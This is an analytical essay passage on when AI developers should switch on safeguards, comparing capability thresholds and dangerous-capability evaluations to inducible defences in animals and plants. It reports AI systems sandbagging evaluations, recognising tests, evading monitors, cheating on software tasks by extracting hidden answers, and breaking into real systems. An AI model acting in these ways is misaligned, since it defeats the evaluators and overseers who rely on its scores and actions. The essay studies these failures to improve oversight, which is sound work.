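Strict security takes up researchers' time as well as computing power. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new controls but gives no figures. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run. Many other research jobs stayed on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems.

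These delays came partly from installing the defence and partly from running it. Moving the work was largely a one-off task that OpenAI would have faced whenever it installed the defence, though an earlier start might have avoided an emergency stop. Running the defence causes continuing friction. Raj reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that every research job at OpenAI that runs AI agents now needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run. A central service checks that each job still has permission, and if the service fails, all the jobs lose access to the models. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

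A developer loses more by delaying a release if its competitors do not slow down too. The Next Web notes that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but expected that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure. Nobody has published a credible estimate of how many customers or months of progress a developer loses by delaying.

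Growing a crest puts a water flea at less of a competitive disadvantage than safeguards put an AI developer, because the flea's neighbours detect the same chemicals and grow crests too. A developer's evaluation triggers only its own safeguards. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the leaders of both companies had called for tighter rules and cited their own voluntary pauses. Rules that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, though they would not make the safeguards themselves less expensive.

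### Where waiting still saves money

Computing is no longer much of a reason to delay screening conversations. In the cost model, if *c* falls from 10 to 1.5 while *m* stays at 1 and *D* at 20, waiting is better only if the capability is more than 40 months away, instead of a little over two. The 1% increase in computing doesn't include staff, testing or refusals, but waiting only postpones the work of building classifiers that a developer expects to need eventually.

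Refusals are now the better reason to delay switching on safeguards. A broad biology classifier on a model that could not help anyone make a weapon would inconvenience biologists without protecting anyone. This supports keeping the classifier ready and setting it to block less on weaker models, but it is a weak reason to have no classifier at all.

Waiting for classifiers to become cheap to run can also be self-defeating. Their running cost fell because people worked on the problem, and Anthropic (2026) says its own if-then commitment made it develop better classifiers. If every developer had waited, the cost might not have fallen.

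The case for waiting is much stronger for the most demanding protection of model weights. Anthropic says that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs" but that higher levels might be impossible for one company alone. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers was "currently not possible". No developer can sensibly apply that standard to every model it trains. In August, OpenAI reserved its strictest research security for work involving Astra, cyber models or other cyber tasks.

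### Safeguards that stay on

An inducible defence can save resources after an attack as well as before one, if it can be switched off. AI developers have rarely switched their safeguards off. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and said in February 2026 that it had been improving them since. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to most internal and external uses of its frontier models. This is more like a one-way developmental switch, in which a cue makes an animal develop defences that it keeps for life, than an immune response that subsides after an infection.

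Three cases are partial exceptions, but none shows a developer deciding that a danger had passed and returning to its earlier level of protection. OpenAI's pauses were temporary, but research resumed under the new controls. Anthropic's August update narrowed what Fable 5's biology classifier blocked but kept the classifier. The most serious exception is a gap in coverage. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers were off for contractors' exchanges over 11 months.

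Long-lasting safeguards make sense when the capability itself lasts, but they make false alarms more wasteful. A water flea that responds to a false alarm may grow one crest it doesn't need, whereas a developer could keep unnecessary safeguards running for years. Retuning limits this waste, and it reduced biology diversions by 85%.

### Who pays and who is harmed

A water flea bears both the burden of its crest and the harm from lacking one, whereas a developer pays for safeguards that mostly protect other people. The trigger that is best for the developer can therefore switch the safeguards on too late for everyone else.

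With the cost model's illustrative figures, if the loss would be 1,000, waiting to switch on the safeguards is justified only while the capability is more than nine years away. A company that would bear a hundredth of that loss could justify waiting until the capability is about five weeks away. The gap between these two limits grows in proportion to the share of the damage that falls on others.

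Developers can reply that this leaves out several things they care about. A company whose model contributed to a catastrophe could be sued, lose customers and face severe regulation. Its staff and owners also live in the society that would be harmed. Safeguards also deprive users of benefits, which count even when they do not appear in the company's accounts. Anthropic makes this last argument about Fable 5, saying that holding the model back until the biology classifier was more precise would have delayed access for everyone by "weeks or months".

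These replies have different effects on timing. Liability and reputation give the developer a reason to act earlier because they increase its own share of the damage. If they raised that share from a hundredth to a tenth, the five weeks in the example would become 11 months. Lost benefits to users are a reason to act later because they increase the cost of safeguards. Doubling *c* to include them would shorten society's nine years to a little over four. Both changes narrow the gap between the developer's figure and society's, but it remains wide.

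Liability is also weakest for the largest catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance. Beyond that point, further damage costs it nothing extra. Victims would also have to show that the model made a difference, which could be difficult if the attacker had used textbooks, other models or expert help as well. Reputational loss is limited in a similar way, since a company cannot lose more than all of its customers.

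## What a capability threshold measures

The trigger determines when a developer starts to bear the burden of its safeguards. Unlike a water flea, which responds to the arrival of its predator, a developer responds to a change in its own model that would let attackers, who may already have been present, do more harm.

One of the two kinds of trigger can be met when the other is not. If a terrorist group began recruiting microbiologists tomorrow, every capability evaluation would return the same result as today. If a developer trained a far more capable model, the results would change and the safeguards would be required, even if nobody had attempted an attack that year.

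### The thresholds in the current policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research. It also has a threshold for misaligned AI systems that depends partly on how people use those systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a kind of threat that has no ready precedent.

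| Threshold | What the model could do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, access controls and security controls |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Let a well-funded team develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon |
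| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or plausibly double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments, externally reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
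| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
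| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | The same halt |
| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | Do AI research at a superhuman level, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same halt |

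At the High threshold, OpenAI's safeguards against misuse must be in place before release, but its security controls must be in place during development. At the Critical threshold, safeguards are also required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, because an insider, a thief or the model itself could cause harm before any release.

Anthropic's entries in the last column are its plans as a single company. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. At the novel-weapons threshold, it recommends making it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which it thinks would probably require security at roughly SL4, the fourth of RAND's security levels. For the same threshold, Anthropic itself commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

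OpenAI's table may soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the start of December 2026, so the April 2025 version still applies. In it, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September.

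Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses critical capability levels for the most serious threats. The company runs early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds, which flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these sit below the critical levels for weapons and misalignment. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. Having several tiers makes the response more graded, and Harvell found that most inducible defences in animals are also graded. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

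Several of these thresholds compare the model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a team with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each model might add only a little to the one before, and none would ever cross the threshold. But a model can cross the threshold when equally helpful models are already free to download, and restricting it then prevents little harm. OpenAI allows for this by letting itself relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

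A definition can also miss a hazard that takes a different form. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and objects to its emphasis on automation. A model might do great harm by making human hackers far more productive, well before it could run an operation by itself.

### From a threshold to a verdict

A threshold describes a capability in words. Nobody can measure that capability directly, so developers use test scores as a proxy. Inferring the capability from the scores takes many judgements, as OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons shows.

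OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. In this one, a person with a basic technical background makes a known biological weapon with the model's help. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat model. Somebody must decide what counts as a basic background and how much help is "meaningful". The framework gives no number for either, such as how many more novices would have to succeed.

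Experts then turn the threat model into tasks. OpenAI's tests cover five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They include questions about fixing laboratory problems. Testers also check whether the model can use tools, for example to order materials online. OpenAI also uses the biological results as indicators for chemical weapons, because it gives priority to the biological threat, which is potentially more severe.

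Combining the stages into one score is difficult because an average can hide a stage at which the novice will probably fail. Suppose a novice must get through all five stages, and success at one does not affect the next. One model gives the novice an 80% chance at every stage, so the overall chance is 33%. Another gives 95% at four stages and 20% at the fifth. Its average is also 80%, but the novice's overall chance is only 16%. A test that reports the average would make the two models look equally dangerous.

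Testers also have to choose which version of the model to test and how to run it. OpenAI uses a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). It still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. Estimating how far the true capability lies above that bound also takes judgement.

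Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High. Passing it does not switch on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The group considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. Two competent groups could follow this procedure with the same model and reach different verdicts.

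Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to settle more of this in advance by relying on prespecified evaluations. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or call for safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The current policy does not specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive. An overall judgement can use better evidence than a fixed test, but outsiders have to trust the people who make it, whereas they can easily check a fixed score, even if it measures the wrong thing.

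The wording of the thresholds also changes. In 2024, Anthropic decided that the ability to replicate autonomously, at the level it had first considered, would not require ASL-3. It revised its threshold for automated research in both April and July 2026, and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". For example, AI might greatly speed up research while other factors slowed it, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which should mark the start of runaway acceleration. A threshold is in this sense a hypothesis about which capabilities are dangerous, and if the hypothesis were wrong, even a perfect test of the named capability would not show whether a model was dangerous.

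Google reaches its verdicts through similar steps. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and considers whether the model might have deliberately underperformed. The outcome can be inconclusive. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the summary "cannot rule out various thresholds".

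OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a simpler measure for standards that all developers would share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever their models were about to pass a set level of capability. The levels would be defined mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and also by other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower figure means better prediction. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

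Perplexity is a single number that can be calculated without a panel of biologists. But it measures general ability, so it is less direct evidence that a model could cause a particular harm. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

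### Defence that rises with what there is to lose

Plants offer a closer parallel to capability thresholds than water fleas do. Plant ecologists developed optimal defence theory in the 1970s to explain why a plant protects some of its parts better than others. The theory predicts more defence in the tissues that contribute most to survival and reproduction, and in those that enemies are most likely to attack, after accounting for the resources that defence uses. A young leaf has most of its working life ahead of it, so losing it harms the plant more than losing an old leaf, and in many species young leaves contain more toxin. The pattern has exceptions, but where it holds, the level of defence varies with the value or age of the tissue, and the plant does not have to detect an insect first.

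The cost model can express the difference. Let *L* again be the damage from an undefended attack, and suppose for simplicity that a constant defence prevents all of it. The defence is worth having once *pL* exceeds *c*, which means once

*L* > *c*/*p*.

For a water flea, the loss from an attack, *L*, is roughly constant over a few days, but the probability of an attack, *p*, jumps when a predator such as a backswimmer arrives. For an AI developer, *p* may hardly change while *L* rises from one model to the next. If safeguards cost *c* = 10 per period and there is one attack in a hundred periods, they become worthwhile when *L* passes 1,000. A capability threshold is an attempt to describe that point in words.

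Harvell's condition that attacks be intermittent is therefore unnecessary here. Even if attackers tried every day, a developer could save something by waiting, as long as its early models were too weak to help them much and it could tell when that was about to change. A low rate of attacks still helps, because it raises *c*/*p* and so lengthens the period in which safeguards are not worth their cost.

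Every capability threshold also relies on an unstated assumption about attackers. If attacks became ten times as frequent, the acceptable *L* in the example would fall from 1,000 to 100, and a much weaker model would need safeguards. The thresholds in the table would not change, because they describe fixed capabilities. Anthropic recommends that the strength of security depend on the strongest plausible attackers, but this changes the defence without changing the capability level that triggers it.

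*p* and *L* are not independent either. Thieves have more reason to steal a better model, much as backswimmers prefer larger prey. If a new model doubled both the probability of an attack and the damage from it, the expected loss would quadruple, but a developer that considered only the damage would estimate that it had doubled.

Strictly, biologists would classify a defence that appears at a set stage of growth as developmental, not induced. If-then commitments fall between the two categories because the trigger is the state of the developer's own model, as in a developmental defence, but the developer does not know that state until it runs the tests. Misses, false alarms and delays therefore matter to the developer as they do to a water flea.

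### Triggers that respond to attackers

Developers watch for attackers, but mostly after a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include threat intelligence (information about who is trying to misuse its models, and how) and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. OpenAI's framework suggests monitoring for harmful requests, banning the accounts responsible and alerting the police. This helps a company adjust a defence that is already on, but the company could also use the same information to decide when to switch the defence on.

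Observed attacks are attractive as triggers because they need much less interpretation than test scores, and a developer whose models nobody misuses would avoid the burden altogether. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological and cyber misuse are relatively low-stakes when a developer keeps the weights and can withdraw the model, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happens. This argument supports triggers based on observed attacks.

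An attack-based trigger has the drawback that it fires only after harm has begun. The water flea's cue is also late, because the chemicals come from a predator that is already eating other animals. The cue still works because a backswimmer takes its prey one at a time, so the survivors can respond. An attack-based trigger for AI similarly depends on small attacks coming before large ones and on someone noticing them.

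These two conditions strongly affect the chance of a warning before the first catastrophe. Suppose small incidents are *s* times as frequent as catastrophic ones, the developer notices a fraction *q* of the small ones, and both kinds occur at random and at steady rates. The chance that the developer notices a small incident before the first catastrophe is then *sq*/(*sq* + 1). If small incidents are 20 times as frequent and the developer notices half, the chance is 91%. If they are only twice as frequent and the developer notices a quarter, it is 33%. The warning helps only if the safeguards are ready before the catastrophe.

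The numbers are invented, but the first case resembles ordinary cybercrime, where attacks are common and most do limited damage. The second is closer to biological weapons, where attempts are rare and a single success could be catastrophic. Withdrawing a model also doesn't stop anyone from using weights they have already stolen. The forum post's argument is therefore much stronger for hacking through a company's own service than for pandemics or stolen weights.

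OpenAI's framework gives a similar reason for not relying on experience. It tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it notes that new risks may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another forum post, says that developers must track risks "long before they become problems". The post is criticising OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from the framework, but the point applies more strongly to a pandemic, which nobody can reverse.

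Even so, incidents have triggered safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its controls after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although Axios reports that the company described the changes as part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. One developer's incident can thus serve as a cue for others before they suffer the same loss, just as the remains of a water flea's neighbours do for the water flea. This works only if developers disclose their incidents promptly.

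A usage threshold avoids some of the delay because it responds to the opportunity for an attack. Anthropic's policy has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and its threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on usage. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if a company gave it more work and wider permissions. Under a related rule at OpenAI, a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting users retrain it or releasing its weights, can require a new assessment.

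Companies can see permissions and workloads in their own records, so they can apply a usage threshold before any harm occurs. But "highly relied on" and "extensive access" are matters of degree, and reliance can grow over months without anyone deciding that it should. A usage threshold also works best for use inside a company or on its service, and covers little of what a thief does with the weights after taking them elsewhere.

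Evidence from threat intelligence that a group is looking for a pathogen raises *p* and can justify safeguards on a model that has not reached the usual threshold. A lack of such evidence is a poor reason to delay safeguards, because a careful attacker may give no sign, and the developer cannot monitor someone running stolen weights on private computers.

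## How reliable dangerous-capability evaluations are as cues

Like a water flea's sensor, a dangerous-capability evaluation can produce misses, failing to reveal a capability the model has, and false alarms, suggesting one it lacks. Doctors can estimate both error rates for a blood test by trying it on people whose condition they know. AI developers have no such reference cases for the worst capabilities, since no model has demonstrably guided a novice to a biological weapon.

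Nobody can therefore state the miss rate of a biological weapons evaluation, but researchers can measure particular causes of error. Some make a model look weaker than it is and others make it look stronger, so a developer cannot correct for all of them by adding a fixed amount to the score.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance, and too little of it causes evaluations to miss dangerous capabilities. Models that fail a task without tools or scaffolding often succeed once testers supply them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really about a test configuration unless it includes how testers elicited the performance.

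Testers can easily vary how many tokens a model may use before they stop it, which is one part of elicitation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how raising this limit affects models' results. The team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. In the main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 made ten attempts at each task from five benchmarks. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of context and submit a new answer after a wrong one. In half of the attempts, they were told whether each answer was correct.

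| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

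Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already allow generous limits on them. HealthBench's usual limit is small, yet all six models stopped improving within it. The averages are rough because the FrontierMath figure rests on 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models on both of the benchmarks with large gains.

Hacking tests show the largest effect. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI data on 71 hacking puzzles, where all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such results into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour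 estimate is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

A low token limit also cuts off the most worrying tasks first, since longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a computer network. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low to reveal a dangerous capability in this year's.

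These gains probably do not carry over in full to biology. In the hacking tests, the models received feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded. This is realistic because a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but someone growing cells may wait days to find out that a step failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with such feedback and only 9 without it. AISI also suggests that extra computing may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

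Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, before OpenAI released it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they describe training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold in both areas. This kind of test is much less likely than prompting alone to miss a dangerous capability, because it imitates what a determined thief would do. The result is only an estimate of the worst case, since someone else may later train the model more skilfully or connect it to better tools.

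### Underperformance and awareness of the test

A larger token limit does not help if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. The other team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three of the others. After another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

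More encouragingly, training on a single correct answer to an evaluation question restored the full performance of every underperforming model in the exercise. It sometimes raised the scores of the ordinary models too, so it was an unreliable way to tell the two kinds apart. The training is still useful to a developer deciding whether to add safeguards, who needs to know what the model can do and doesn't need to know why its first score was low.

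This remedy has limits. The test questions had clear right answers, whereas many questions about weapons do not. Both underperforming models came from the same base model, and their trainers had built in the behaviour. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperformed because of goals it had acquired might be harder to correct.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected. That result came from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, so it isn't evidence that models underperform without such pressure.

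A model that underperformed only in tests would have to recognise them, and current models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

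Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models would notice without being asked. They also collect reports of models saying, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports that reasoning about the test emerged in OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning aimed purely at capability. This matters for the cue because awareness can grow as a by-product of making models more capable.

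The rates differ greatly between sets of tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate of remarks about being tested, but reports it as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. On hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, that reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of episodes where the model responded once and 6% of those where it acted step by step. Most of the episodes that suggested suspicion came from a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

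It is less clear whether the suspicion changes what a model does. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. That is a correlation, and the tasks that looked most like tests may have been the ones with the most obvious hazards. SayDo also describes an episode in which the model reasoned that the scene was a simulated evaluation and still took the unsafe action. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But when Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

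Nearly all of this evidence is about how models behave, but the cue for safeguards depends on what they can do. Test awareness causes a miss only if it lowers a model's scores on capability tests, and none of these studies shows that happening without training or instructions. Too small a testing budget is currently a better-documented cause of misses than concealment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment, because models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

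### Saturated tests and slow trials

In biology the difficulty is different, because models now do too well on the tests. In February 2026, Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

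Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would pass a quick test 99% of the time. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by about ten. If 90% pass, it multiplies the odds by only 1.1, though a failure still divides them by ten. A saturated test can therefore still clear a weak model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a strong one is dangerous.

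*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial, which shows how hard it is to make these evaluations more reliable. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

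The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

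The main result does not prove that the models were harmless, because its 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. If 6.6% is the true rate without models, the rate with them could be between about 2% and 17%. The tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

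The trial supports the suspicion that quick tests produce false alarms. Models that outperform experts on written questions about laboratory work gave novices at most modest help in an actual laboratory. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which novices would struggle to notice, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. But the trial may also suffer from weak elicitation. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, so more practised users might have got more help from the same models.

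The study's timing limits its value as a cue even more than its size does. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and got access to GPT-5 only in the second half of the study. The last session was on 22 August 2025, but the results did not appear until 18 February 2026, after Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had been released. Hong and colleagues say that their findings may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

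### When the model cheats

A computer can check the answers in a software test, which removes much of the doubt that surrounds a biology trial. It does not stop a model from cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its suite of software tasks, to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

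| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and each way of treating cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes treats skill at finding loopholes as engineering skill. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. That loss matters because only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's January 2026 description of the suite.

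METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend is least reliable as evidence when a model has departed from it, which is when developers most need a cue.

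### The defence of evaluations

The best reply to these objections is that evaluators do not have to rely on one score. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it compared its time-horizon estimate with other benchmarks and with its staff's impressions of the model. It also ran further checks that it was not dramatically underestimating what the model could do.

Combining weak tests can greatly reduce misses if their errors are unrelated. Three tests that each miss 30% of dangerous models will then all miss the same model only 2.7% of the time. But if all three miss for the same reason, such as a token limit that is too low, the combination will still miss nearly 30%. Raising the limit would then help more than adding a fourth test with the same limit. Combining tests also increases false alarms. If three tests each give a false alarm 10% of the time and their errors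 are unrelated, at least one of them will give a false alarm 27% of the time.

Safety margins are another defence. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected an upper bound on benchmark performance over the following six months. Such a margin should absorb small errors, but some known errors are larger. AISI's hacking horizon rose from 2 hours to 14 with a higher token limit, which is 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, so the lower limit understated capability by about 13 months of progress. AISI also found that the recent trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, but even at that pace the gap is about eight months, more than a six-month margin would cover. The comparison is only illustrative, because METR's margin applies to its own software tasks.

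Outside testers can catch errors that a developer has overlooked or has reasons to play down. They can also report that a test did not work, which a company about to release a model may be reluctant to do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A refusal like this is much more useful for deciding on safeguards than a favourable but unreliable result.

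But outside testers still depend on the developer. Many of METR's checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on assurances from OpenAI, including an assurance that METR had not missed any elicitation techniques. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information. It therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

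### Cyber, automated research and biology

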